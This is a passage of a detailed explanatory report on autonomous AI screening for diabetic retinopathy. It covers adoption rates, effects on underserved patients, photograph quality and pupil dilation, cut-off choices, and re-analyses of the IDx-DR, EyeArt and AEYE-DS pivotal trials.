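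Insurance claims also suggest low use. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found 14,133 paid uses of AI software of any kind among 15,994,063 privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. A heart-scan tool accounted for 10,575 of them, so eye tests made up at most the other 3,558. The adults studied include people without diabetes, so the rate of use can't be compared directly with the rate from the health records.

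Hanhart and colleagues cite the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 sites use IDx-DR, which suggests wider use than the 2023 testing rate does. At that rate, the roughly 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes would have had fewer than 18,000 AI tests that year, from all manufacturers together. Spread over 1,000 sites, that is about one test every three weeks at each.

The two counts may be from different years, and the 62 organizations may not be typical of the country. Some clinics may also test patients without billing under the code. But many clinics with the software were probably using it very little.

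Both studies end in 2023, before the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for a handheld camera. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* reports that in 2026 AEYE Health announced a wider rollout of a link to Epic, a widely used record system. The link lets staff order the test and receive the result in the patient's record. That could remove an obstacle, since checking security and connecting the technology to the hospital's systems took about a year at Stanford, according to Harvard Public Health. In April 2025, Nagy, Westlund and colleagues registered a study that will extend the count of AI tests through 2024.

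### Whether the test reaches underserved patients

In the health-record study, almost half of the patients who had the AI test were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other eye imaging. More than 80% lived in the South. This is encouraging, but there were so few tests that a handful of southern hospital groups could account for much of the pattern.

The evidence from Johns Hopkins Medicine is better because researchers could compare its clinics before and after some of them adopted the software. The comparison covered more than 17,000 adults with diabetes in each year, 2019 and 2021. Yearly eye testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics that adopted the software than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others.

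The AI clinics also served poorer patients, with a mean income of $63,400 in 2021, compared with $98,000 at the other clinics, according to Optometry Times' *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease*. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients but did not assign the clinics at random, and the pandemic may have affected the clinics differently. One researcher, Michael Abràmoff, founded IDx.

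A later Johns Hopkins study, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), linked AI screening to more African American patients arriving at eye care. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes the result as more referrals, a different outcome, and calls the findings exploratory.

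Johns Hopkins is a large, well-equipped hospital group. Steinzor and Armstrong point out that many AI tools are expensive and hard to introduce, and that understaffed clinics often lack the time to take the pictures. The clinics whose patients most need the test may therefore be the least able to offer it. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* reports that a randomized trial is testing this more directly in federally funded safety-net clinics, with patients who have gone 11 months without screening.

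Children are another group with low screening rates. IDx-DR's label does not cover them, and the FDA received no pediatric data in 2018. The later ACCESS trial did test AI screening in young people.

A camera in a family doctor's clinic also doesn't reach people who don't have a family doctor. England's national program invites people with diabetes to screening, and 82.7% of them attended in 2017–18, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The program used human graders. The United States has no such program, so clinics can usually offer the test only to people with diabetes who visit for another reason.

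## Taking the photographs, and the patients whose eyes cannot be read

After a clinic chooses a patient, someone, usually a medical assistant, photographs the retina through the pupil. Some patients go home without a disease result because their photographs fail the software's quality check. The share who do depends mostly on whether the clinic uses eye drops to widen the pupils. Published rates also differ because researchers count different things.

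### The IDx-DR imaging protocol

Before the 2017 trial, the novice operators took a four-hour course in which they learned to take the pictures, improve them after a rejection and send them to the software. According to the FDA's summary in Innolitics, they also had to document that they had successfully photographed ten people. They got no further training once the trial began.

Abràmoff and colleagues describe the procedure for each patient:

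1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic disc and one on the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. Each covers 45 degrees of the retina.
2. An image-quality algorithm checks the four photographs. Separate detectors test whether the right area is in view and whether the focus, color balance and exposure are good enough. If the set fails, the software tells the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality.
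3. The operator can make three attempts.
4. If all three fail, the patient gets drops of tropicamide, a drug that widens the pupil. The operator waits until both pupils are at least 5 mm across or 30 minutes have passed.
5. The operator can then make three more attempts. If those fail too, the final output is "insufficient quality".

### What the drops add

In the trial, 64.7% of patients needed only one attempt, and 23.6% needed drops. The published percentages for each number of attempts add up to 100, so they must leave out the patients who never got a result. Applying them to the 819 patients in the analysis, and adding the 33 whom Abràmoff and colleagues count as unreadable, gives approximate numbers for each attempt:

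| Attempt | Drops | Patients photographed | Patients who got a result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 852 | 530 | 62% |
| 2 | No | 322 | 70 | 22% |
| 3 | No | 252 | 26 | 10% |
| 4 | Yes | 226 | 161 | 71% |
| 5 | Yes | 65 | 28 | 43% |
| 6 | Yes | 37 | 4 | 11% |

Retaking the photographs without dilating drops soon stops helping. A second attempt can fix bad aim or a blink, but it can't widen a small pupil, and each flash may shrink the pupil for a while. With drops, the software could read most of the eyes that had failed three times.

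Without drops, the software would have given a result to about 626 of the 852 patients, or 73%, compared with the 96% who got one with drops. A clinic that buys IDx-DR because of the 96% figure but doesn't use drops should expect something closer to 73%, even if its staff are as good as the trial's.

### How imageability depends on the denominator

As a formula,

imageability = patients with a disease result / all patients counted.

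The numerator in the trial is always 819, but there are several possible denominators:

| Patients counted | Calculation | Imageability |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a reference grade, if 33 were unreadable | 819/852 | 96.1% |
| Those with a reference grade, if 38 were unreadable | 819/857 | 95.6% |
| Everyone who completed all procedures | 819/892 | 91.8% |
| Everyone who enrolled | 819/900 | 91.0% |

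The FDA's summary contains the first two counts. In one passage, 33 patients had an "insufficient quality" result or no recorded output, and 40 had no usable grade from the reading center that supplied the reference standard. In another, the numbers are 38 and 35. Both pairs add up to the 73 patients missing from the analysis, so the two passages apparently classify five people differently. The FDA then reports imageability as 819/852, right after giving 857 as the number of patients with a grade. The slip changes the result by only half a percentage point.

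The choice between 852 and 892 matters more. The larger denominator includes 40 people whom the reading center could not grade, but the software may well have read their photographs. If it read all 40, imageability would be 859/892, or 96.3%, and if it read none, 91.8%. In a worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues gave each of these patients the opposite of the software's diagnosis. That only makes sense if the software had produced one, so the true figure is probably close to 96.3%. The 92% therefore better describes the share of patients the researchers could analyze than the share the software could read.

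### Counting the unreadable patients in the accuracy figures

The trial's published sensitivity and specificity leave these patients out. If the FDA's count of 38 is right, it is possible to put them back in, because the reading center found that 10 of them had mtmDR and 28 did not:

| How the 38 patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
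| As referrals | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/649 = 85.7% |
| As "not detected" | 173/208 = 83.2% | 584/649 = 90.0% |

If the clinic refers every patient whose photographs are unreadable, the ten with mtmDR reach a specialist, and sensitivity rises slightly. Specificity falls by almost four points because 28 people without mtmDR are also referred. If the clinic does nothing, the ten become missed cases, on top of the 25 the software missed on readable photographs.

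The real outcome lies between these two. If a fraction *f* of the patients with unreadable images is eventually examined, the screening visit leads to detecting (173 + 10*f*)/208 of the disease. If half of them are examined, that is 85.6%.

About 26% of the unreadable patients had mtmDR, compared with about 24% of the others. With only 38 unreadable patients, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 42%, but the result gives no reason to think they are at low risk. The worst-case analysis by Abràmoff and colleagues concerns only the patients without a reference grade, so it doesn't cover these 38.

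The FDA's summary of EyeArt v2.2.0 does include this kind of calculation. With the Topcon camera, EyeArt flagged 68 of the 72 diseased eyes it could read (94.4%). Two more diseased eyes were unreadable, and counting them as errors lowers sensitivity to 91.9%.

### The EyeArt and AEYE-DS trials

The manufacturers of the later systems report higher imageability, especially without drops:

| System and study | Counted by | Without drops | With drops if needed |
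|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2017 trial | Patient | About 73% | 96.1% |
| EyeArt v2.1.0, first trial | Eye | 86.6% | 97.3% |
| EyeArt v2.2.0, photographs from the first trial | Eye | 88.4% | 99.1% |
| EyeArt v2.2.0, later trial | Patient | 90.4% | 98.9% (Topcon), 99.0% (Canon) |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon | Patient | About 88% | 99.1% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld Aurora, two trials | Patient | About 90% | 99.3% and 99% |

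The trials enrolled different patients, so small differences between them mean little. The difference in the need for drops is harder to dismiss. About 27 in 100 patients in the IDx-DR trial would have had no result without drops, compared with 10 to 12 in 100 in the patient-level figures for the other systems.

The share of eyes a system can read is usually higher than the share of patients with two readable eyes, because a patient with one unreadable eye still contributes a readable one. If EyeArt v2.1.0 could read 86.6% of eyes without drops, the share of patients with two readable eyes could be between 73% (if no patient had two unreadable eyes) and 86.6% (if unreadable eyes always occurred in pairs).

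*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, shows the size of the effect with real patients, although a human grader judged the photographs. Of 587 patients, 20 had one ungradable eye and 52 had two, so 10.6% of eyes were ungradable and 12.3% of patients had at least one ungradable eye.

The less favorable figure may be the one that applies in the clinic. EyeArt gives separate results for each eye, but researchers in Oslo found that version 2.1.0 reported both eyes as ungradable whenever one was. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* explains that they got around this by uploading the gradable eye's photographs twice. A clinic that did the same would have a result for only one eye and would still need to have the other examined.

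Rates per photograph are even harder to interpret. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* covers 19,408 photographs from 4,852 people, four per person, taken with eight types of camera, and 20.9% of the photographs were ungradable. Ungradable photographs tend to come from the same difficult eyes, so the share of people with four gradable ones is probably much higher than the 39% expected if ungradable photographs occurred at random.

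AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye, which might let it accept more patients on the first attempt. In the IDx-DR trial, about 62% of patients passed the first attempt with four photographs. As a rough estimate, if each photograph had failed independently, 89% of single photographs would have passed, and a system that needed only two, one per eye, would have accepted about 79% of patients. The real advantage is smaller because failures cluster in the same people, and a single photograph of each eye also shows less of the retina.

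The denominator for the AEYE-DS percentages is also unclear. The accuracy figures that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report for the first trial correspond to 462 people, and an imageability of 99.1% fits 462 out of 466. But the participant table lists 517 people. Some of the other 51 probably lacked a usable reference grade, as in the IDx-DR trial. Dividing 462 by 517 would give 89%.

### When a high rate is a bad sign

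A manufacturer can raise imageability by making the quality check less strict. EyeArt's new check accepted more of the same stored photographs, and sensitivity went from 94.4% to 95.1% while specificity hardly changed, so the old check was apparently rejecting photographs that the software could read well. The new check in IDx-DR v2.3, by contrast, lowered imageability.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a different result for another system, tested in India. The software accepted 682 of 686 eyes, or 99.5%. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, and the software flagged only 8% of those 50. It also detected only about a quarter of the macular edema, though poor photographs may not be the main reason.

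Imageability is therefore worth little without the software's accuracy on the photographs it accepts. If the software rejects many pictures, it creates extra work, but the patients learn that the test failed. If it accepts an unreadable picture and reports no disease, the patient has no way of knowing that the test failed.

### Stanford's clinics

Stanford's screening program gives the most detailed picture of IDx-DR in ordinary American clinics. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examines the program at five primary care and two endocrinology clinics. For the first 18 months, retina specialists read the photographs remotely. The clinics then used IDx-DR for 12 months, with the same type of camera and largely the same medical assistants.

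The program didn't use drops. Before the photographs, patients sat for two minutes in a dark, windowless room with their eyes closed so that their pupils would widen naturally. Assistants learned to repeat the photographs up to four times. IDx-DR gave a disease result at 776 of 1,222 visits, or 63.5%. (The paper also gives 62.5% in places, but the counts support the higher figure.)

The trial's rate with drops was about 33 points higher. Roughly 23 of those points match the difference drops made within the trial. The other ten could be due to the patients, the operators or the conditions in busy clinics, and the study can't separate these.

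Retina specialists looked at nearly all of the rejected sets and could interpret 88.1% of them. This is partly because IDx-DR rejects all four photographs if one fails, whereas a person can work with the other three. The specialists could also adjust the brightness and contrast.

It's less clear how many of these photographs were good enough to rule out disease. When three specialists reviewed a subset of 223 rejected sets together, they judged 77.7% readable. Their review seems to explain why the paper gives two totals for the software and specialists combined, 95.6% of visits by the single specialist's judgment and 91.6% by the panel's. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers in one urban program rejected from 3% to 27% of images, so human judgment is an unreliable standard for deciding whether the software rejected too many photographs.

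IDx-DR detected mtmDR at about 147 visits in Stanford's program. If the program had referred all of those patients and everyone without a result, it would have sent 593 of 1,222 people to an eye doctor, three-quarters of them only because IDx-DR could not read their photographs. Having a specialist read the rejected photographs avoids most of those appointments, but the program then depends on human readers for more than a third of its visits.

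Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2*, report that the rate rose from 62.3% to 71.2% in the second year, after the program introduced more targeted operator training and reports on how much each camera was used. Better training brought Stanford close to the 73% that the IDx-DR trial achieved without drops. The program also added sites that year, so the two groups of patients and operators weren't identical.

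Even with drops, clinics don't always get gradable photographs from as large a share of patients as the trial did. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) describes a screening study of 1,052 patients in which 45% needed drops. Even with them, only 91.7% of patients had gradable photographs.

A low rate makes the benefit of screening much less predictable. Suppose that the software finds 87.4% of the disease in readable eyes, as in the trial, and that disease is equally common in unreadable ones. If *g* is the share of patients whom the software can read and *f* the share of the others who get an examination, the program finds

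*g* × 87.4% + (1 − *g*) × *f*

of the disease, counting the examination as perfect. At an imageability of 96%, this is between 84% and 88%, whatever happens to the unreadable patients. At Stanford's 63.5%, it could be anything from 55% to 92%. The algorithm would be equally accurate in both clinics.

### Why clinics don't always use drops

England's national program routinely gives patients dilating drops before taking two photographs of each eye, according to Retinal Physician. With IDx-DR and its successors, patients get drops only if the first attempts at photographs fail, so most avoid the wait and several hours of blurred vision.

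Many American clinics don't use dilating drops. Dow and colleagues mention as reasons concern about side effects, rules about which staff may give the drops, and a lack of people to give them and watch patients afterwards. One rare side effect is a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure in people whose eyes drain poorly. The AEYE-DS trials excluded patients with a history of this problem.

Primary care sites gave dilating drops in the IDx-DR trial, which contradicts the general claim by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues that only eye care providers can dilate pupils. Dilation can still be impractical in primary care, because a patient who has come about their blood sugar may not have half an hour to spare, or may need to drive home.

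### Which patients are hard to photograph

The camera has to send light in through the pupil and collect the reflection, so a small pupil gives a dark or shadowed picture. A cataract clouds the lens and blurs the picture even when the pupil is wide. Small pupils and cataracts are both more common in older people and in those who have had diabetes longer, according to *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, which covers a remote-reading program for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Long-standing diabetes also makes retinopathy more likely, so the patients who most need a result are often harder to photograph.

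The first EyeArt trial fits this pattern. Innolitics' *EyeArt* shows that the software could read 89% to 94% of eyes at the first attempt without drops in the primary care groups, but only 82% to 84% in the eye clinic groups. The eye clinic patients were older, averaging about 60 compared with about 52 in primary care.

For IDx-DR, the trial paper compares the 819 patients in the analysis with the 73 who were missing from it. Its counts give these rates:

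| Group | Missing from the analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 38 of 604 | 6.3% |
| 65 or older | 35 of 288 | 12.2% |
| Clear or artificial lens | 38 of 772 | 4.9% |
| Cloudy lens, or lens that could not be graded | 35 of 120 | 29.2% |
| White | 34 of 557 | 6.1% |
| Black | 34 of 265 | 12.8% |

About half of these 73 patients were missing because they had no reference grade, so the table doesn't show how often the software itself failed in each group. The lens comparison is also partly circular, since someone without usable photographs of the lens may well lack usable photographs of the retina too.

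Abràmoff and colleagues reported a significant difference only for the lens, not for mean age or race. But a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The comparison doesn't adjust for age or cataracts, and it can't show whether the software or the reading center was responsible. The gap is still worth investigating, because the Johns Hopkins results suggest that AI screening helps Black patients in particular, and they benefit less if more of them leave without a result.

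The trials give little sign that it matters much which authorized camera is used. EyeArt read almost the same share of patients with the Canon and Topcon cameras, and AEYE-DS did about as well with the handheld Aurora as with the tabletop Topcon. But the operators were newly trained and working in a study, so these results don't show how a handheld camera performs after a year in a busy clinic.

Practice probably matters more than the camera. The IDx-DR trial enrolled about 90 patients per site in roughly six months, or three to four a week. If the typical clinic with the software performs one test every few weeks, as the 2023 figures suggest, its operators get far less practice. Staff turnover makes this worse, because each new assistant starts over with the training course. The effect is hard to quantify, but the improvement at Stanford shows that imageability depends partly on things a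 clinic can change.

### After "insufficient quality"

IDx-DR's label has a general instruction to retest or refer, and a stronger warning for patients whose photographs fail even with dilating drops. The warning is that these patients may have vision-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. A clinic that doesn't use drops can't tell these patients apart from people who just have small pupils.

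At Stanford, a specialist reads the rejected photographs, but this service is not part of the authorized product. Dow and colleagues noted in 2023 that the FDA had authorized no diagnostic device designed for a human to take over in this way. A clinic that wants such a service has to organize it separately, and the patient doesn't get a result during the visit.

Estimates of how many patients with ungradable photographs have eye disease vary widely. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a figure of 50% for any significant eye disease, including cataracts. The program for American Indians and Alaska Natives checked the records of 799 patients with ungradable photographs who had a dilated examination within a year. Of these, 0.6% had severe retinopathy, 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy and 2.9% had macular edema. Another 24% had a diagnosis of retinopathy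 with no severity recorded, so the share above the referral threshold could be much higher. The sample also leaves out everyone who didn't go for an examination.

When patients do go, an eye doctor can nearly always tell whether they have mtmDR. At Stanford, eye doctors examined in person 36 eyes that neither the software nor the specialist could read from photographs. One had a cataract too dense to see through. Of the other 35, three had mtmDR.

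## Turning photographs into a result: the algorithm, the threshold and the pivotal trials

Once IDx-DR has accepted four photographs, it returns a result within seconds. It measures signs of disease in the photographs, combines the measurements into one score and compares the score with a cut-off. People made the important choices when they built the software and set the cut-off. The main evidence that they chose well comes from trials that the manufacturers paid for.

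### From photographs to a score

IDx-DR has separate detectors for the lesions that doctors associate with diabetic retinopathy, including microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates (yellowish deposits from leaking vessels), according to Abràmoff and colleagues. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, image-recognition software that learns from examples. IDx trained each network on small patches of retinal photographs, more than a million in all, to recognize one type of lesion. The microaneurysm detector uses an older method, which compares the photograph with a bank of set features at several scales.

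IDx separately trained another algorithm that combines the detectors' outputs into one value for the whole examination. The trial paper doesn't report how much weight each lesion gets, and IDx doesn't release the source code. The clinic receives only the final answer, so when the software flags a patient, the doctor can't look up which lesions it found.

Other developers train a network on whole photographs that human readers have graded without marking the lesions. Training adjusts the network until its output matches the grades, and the network may rely on patterns that no doctor has named. The best-known early example is a 2016 network by Gulshan and colleagues. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of the field, credits it as the first proof that deep learning could diagnose the disease accurately.

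Retinal Physician reports that this network had an area under the curve of 0.991. This is the chance that software scores a randomly chosen photograph with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. IDx-DR's algorithm reached 0.980 in a laboratory test. The two tests used different photographs, so the small gap is weak evidence of which design is better.

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that because lesion detectors overlap, a small disturbance in the photograph is less likely to change the result. They also argue that the design reduces the risk of racial bias, because a hemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in a patient of any race.

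The second argument is only partly convincing. A lesion may mean the same thing in everyone, but the detector still has to find it against a retina whose color varies from person to person. In the trial, race had no significant effect on accuracy, but only 198 of the participants analyzed had the disease, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

Lesion detectors can't measure the swelling of macular edema in a flat photograph, so they have to infer it from exudates or other damage nearby.

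EyeArt has elements of both designs. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes several deep neural networks, each with its own classification task, whose outputs the software combines. Eyenuk trained the system on 375,000 images. AEYE Health has published less about its algorithm, which Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe only as a "sophisticated, novel deep learning methodology."

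### Choosing the cut-off

The software produces a score on a scale, but the clinic needs a yes or a no. Patients whose score reaches the cut-off are referred, and those with a lower score are advised to rescreen in 12 months.

No cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, because some patients just over the disease threshold get lower scores than some patients just under it. Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have mtmDR, and could choose among three cut-offs. The counts are invented, though the middle row is close to IDx-DR's accuracy in the trial:

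| Cut-off | Patients with mtmDR flagged | Patients with mtmDR missed | Patients without mtmDR flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| Middle | 87 | 13 | 94 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 225 |

Lowering the cut-off from middle to low finds 8 more patients with the disease but sends 131 more people to an eye doctor unnecessarily, or about 16 for each extra case found. Raising it from middle to high avoids 49 unnecessary referrals but misses 7 more cases, or 7 referrals avoided for each extra case missed.

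Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary referral. Say that it is *M* times as bad, and that a patient with a certain score has a probability *q* of having the disease. Referring that patient avoids an expected harm of *q* × *M* and costs 1 − *q*, so the clinic should refer when

*q* > 1 / (1 + *M*).

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the clinic should refer anyone with more than a 5% chance of disease.

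But *M* isn't the same for everyone. Missing proliferative retinopathy is much worse than missing a case barely over the threshold. A miss also matters more in a patient who is unlikely to come back next year, and an unnecessary referral does more harm where the eye clinic has a six-month waiting list. A human reader who knows these things can refer more or less readily. IDx fixed one cut-off before the trial, and the software applied it to every participant.

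The first AEYE-DS trial gives a real example of the trade-off, although AEYE Health changed the number of photographs and not the cut-off. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, a copy of the FDA's summary, reports the software's accuracy on the same patients with one photograph per eye and with two:

| Photographs per eye | Patients with mtmDR flagged | Patients without mtmDR flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 of 57 (93.0%) | 35 of 405 (8.6%) |
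| 2 | 54 of 57 (94.7%) | 46 of 405 (11.4%) |

With a second photograph, the software found one more patient with the disease and raised 11 more false alarms. The lower limit for specificity with two photographs was 85.2%, short of the company's goal of 87%. Even with two photographs, the software missed three of the 57 patients with the disease. The argument in the summary that the extra false alarms are acceptable and involve no risks therefore overstates the case, since it rests partly on the claim that the software will not miss such patients. The FDA cleared both options, so clinics can use either.

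### The IDx-DR trial

IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites between January and July 2017. Partway through, it began to seek out people with high blood sugar, mainly those with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) above 9%. This step, called enrichment, was meant to find enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. In the final analysis, 101 of the 319 participants recruited through enrichment (32%) had mtmDR, compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%).

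After the software produced its result, a certified photographer took four stereoscopic pairs of widefield photographs of each eye through dilated pupils, along with an OCT scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The patient's worse eye determined the grade. This is a demanding standard, because the readers' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's and also showed depth.

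The results for the 819 people with both a software result and a grade were:

| | Has mtmDR | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Observed sensitivity was therefore 173/198 (87.4%) and specificity was 556/621 (89.5%). The trial's official figures come from a statistical model and differ slightly, with a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

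The model estimates specificity for patients enrolled without enrichment. That estimate is higher than the overall specificity, so specificity among the enriched patients must have been lower, about 87%. The software apparently produces more false positives in people with poorly controlled diabetes, perhaps because more of them have mild retinopathy that falls just short of the threshold. The FDA's summary in Innolitics describes the sensitivity figure as corrected for enrichment too, but Abràmoff and colleagues say the plan included no such correction.

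The FDA and IDx had agreed in advance on thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both results exceeded them. The formal statistical test was less strict. It required the trial only to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or lower and a specificity of 77.5% or lower, and the trial did so comfortably. The confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, so the trial didn't rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. The interval for specificity was entirely above 82.5%.

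The FDA also reports a worst-case analysis, which assumes that all 35 people the reading center couldn't grade had mtmDR. This gives a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%. Abràmoff and colleagues report the same percentages for a different calculation, which assumes that 40 people each had the opposite of whatever the software reported. The FDA's description can't be quite right, because adding only people with the disease wouldn't change specificity. In either case, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 76.7%, which is still above 75%.

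An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, about ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues offer several explanations. In the laboratory, the experts graded the same flat photographs as the software, so they had no extra information. In the trial, newly trained staff took the photographs for the software, while professionals took the ones for the expert readers. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which avoids some of the biases of a laboratory collection. The gap is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure that comes only from stored images.

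IDx paid for the trial. Abràmoff, the lead author, was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. Another author owned shares, and the statistician who analyzed the data received consulting fees from IDx. Two of the five authors declared no competing interests.

The trial had unusually strong safeguards against interference by IDx. A contract research organization managed the data and monitored the sites. Another outside firm locked the software before the trial, held the images and results, and kept IDx away from the system until the data were final. These measures made it hard for IDx to adjust its software or its numbers during the trial. They didn't affect earlier choices, such as which patients to enroll and what sensitivity to aim for, though the FDA had a say in the design.

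### What IDx-DR missed

The software missed 25 people with mtmDR, none of them at ETDRS level 43 or higher. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy. In the published counts, one of the 25 had macular edema that the readers could see in the photographs, so the other 24 must have had level 35 retinopathy, the lowest level that counts as mtmDR, without visible edema.

The American Academy of Ophthalmology advised more frequent follow-up for such patients, not immediate evaluation, so missing one usually delays closer monitoring rather than treatment.

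Splitting the 198 patients by severity shows how sensitivity depends on who has the disease:

| Severity, from photographs | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Level 35–47, no visible edema | 136 of 160 | 85.0% |
| Level 53 or higher, or visible edema | 37 of 38 | 97.4% |

The second row matters more for preventing blindness, but it includes only 38 people. Finding all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy is a good result, but that sample is also small. Software that misses one case in six would still find all 16 about 5% of the time.

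Edema that the readers couldn't see in photographs is a bigger worry. OCT found edema at the center of the macula in 13 people whose photographs showed none, and the software cleared 3 of them. Under the academy's advice, all 13 needed immediate evaluation. The headline sensitivity uses a reference standard based on photographs alone, so the trial counted the software's result as correct for any of the three who had no more than mild retinopathy. When the reference standard includes OCT, sensitivity is 85.9%.

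The software flagged 10 of the 13, more than might be expected from photographs in which expert readers saw no edema. The published figures don't show why. The software may have detected exudates or hemorrhages, which often occur alongside edema, or these patients may have had enough retinopathy to qualify anyway.

Specificity was higher in people over 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that some of the 65 false alarms arose because the shiny surface of a younger retina can look like exudates to the software. The software also flagged 13 (50%) of the 26 people with drusen (deposits that are an early sign of age-related macular degeneration) or a related thinning of the retina, compared with 29% of all participants. The numbers are small, and some of the 13 may have had mtmDR as well. But if the software sometimes mistakes drusen for exudates, eye doctors will find a different disease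 in some of the people it wrongly refers.

### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Eyenuk's trial of EyeArt began in April 2017, while IDx was still enrolling patients, and ended in May 2018. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports results for 893 people at 15 primary care and eye care sites. Without dilation, sensitivity for mtmDR was 95.5% (92.4% to 98.5%) and specificity was 85.0% (82.6% to 87.4%). This trial also used enrichment for part of the time, and correcting for it raises specificity to 87.8%.

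The FDA based its decision on a smaller group. According to its summary in Innolitics, the analysis left out people from retina clinics, people with a recorded history of retinopathy, and people under 22, among others, which brought the number down to 655. The summary divides them into four groups:

| Group | People | Sensitivity (eyes) | Specificity (eyes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, enrolled in sequence | 45 | 11/11 = 100% | 69/75 = 92.0% |
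| Eye clinics, enrolled in sequence | 190 | 37/39 = 94.9% | 281/324 = 86.7% |
| Primary care, enrichment allowed | 335 | 92/99 = 92.9% | 457/534 = 85.6% |
| Eye clinics, enrichment allowed | 85 | 28/29 = 96.6% | 115/135 = 85.2% |
| All four | 655 | 168/178 = 94.4% | 922/1,068 = 86.3% |

The group in the first row, which most resembles ordinary primary care, has the best results and by far the fewest people. With no misses among 11 diseased eyes, the true sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 74%.

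EyeArt's separate result for vision-threatening retinopathy was positive for 38 of the 41 eyes that had it and negative for 1,102 of the 1,189 that didn't (92.7% in both cases). The reference standard came from the same reading center as in the IDx-DR trial. Two graders read each set of photographs, and a third settled significant disagreements. The standard didn't include OCT, so missing edema that was visible only on an OCT scan couldn't be counted as an error by EyeArt.

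Eyenuk sponsored the trial, which was funded by industry and by US National Institutes of Health grants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registry, *Assessment of EyeArt as an Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Tool*. The trial wasn't independent, despite the public funding, because Eyenuk makes EyeArt.

In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues published three trials of AEYE-DS together. None of them used enrichment:

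| | AEYE-1 | AEYE-2 | AEYE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 7 in the US, 1 in Israel | People from AEYE-1 | 5 in the US |
| Enrollment | October 2020 to November 2021 | – | March to September 2023 |
| Participants | 531 | 317 | 362 |
| Camera | Topcon (tabletop) | Aurora (handheld) | Aurora (handheld) |
| Sensitivity | 93% (83% to 97%) | 92% (79% to 97%) | 93% (80% to 97%) |
| Specificity | 91% (88% to 94%) | 94% (90% to 96%) | 89% (85% to 92%) |

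The photographers were again novices, and three readers at an independent reading center supplied the grades without knowing the software's results. As with IDx-DR, the software flagged everyone at level 43 or higher in all three trials.

The paper's title says "over 1,200 patients", but AEYE-2 photographed people from AEYE-1 a second time with the handheld camera, so the trials included about 890 different people. Few of them had the disease. The AEYE-1 analysis included 57 people with mtmDR, and the software missed 4 of them. The percentages for the other two trials are consistent with 3 missed cases out of 37 in one and 3 out of 40 in the other.

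AEYE-1 passed a harder statistical test than IDx-DR did. Its goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the lower limits of both confidence intervals exceeded them, as the test required. The handheld point estimates also exceeded these goals, as Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say, but the lower limits for sensitivity, 79% and 80%, did not. The handheld trials would have needed more people with the disease to pass the same test.

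In AEYE-3, sensitivity fell from 93% to 90% under a stricter reference standard in which the readers' grades included OCT, according to the FDA. In AEYE-2, it stayed the same.

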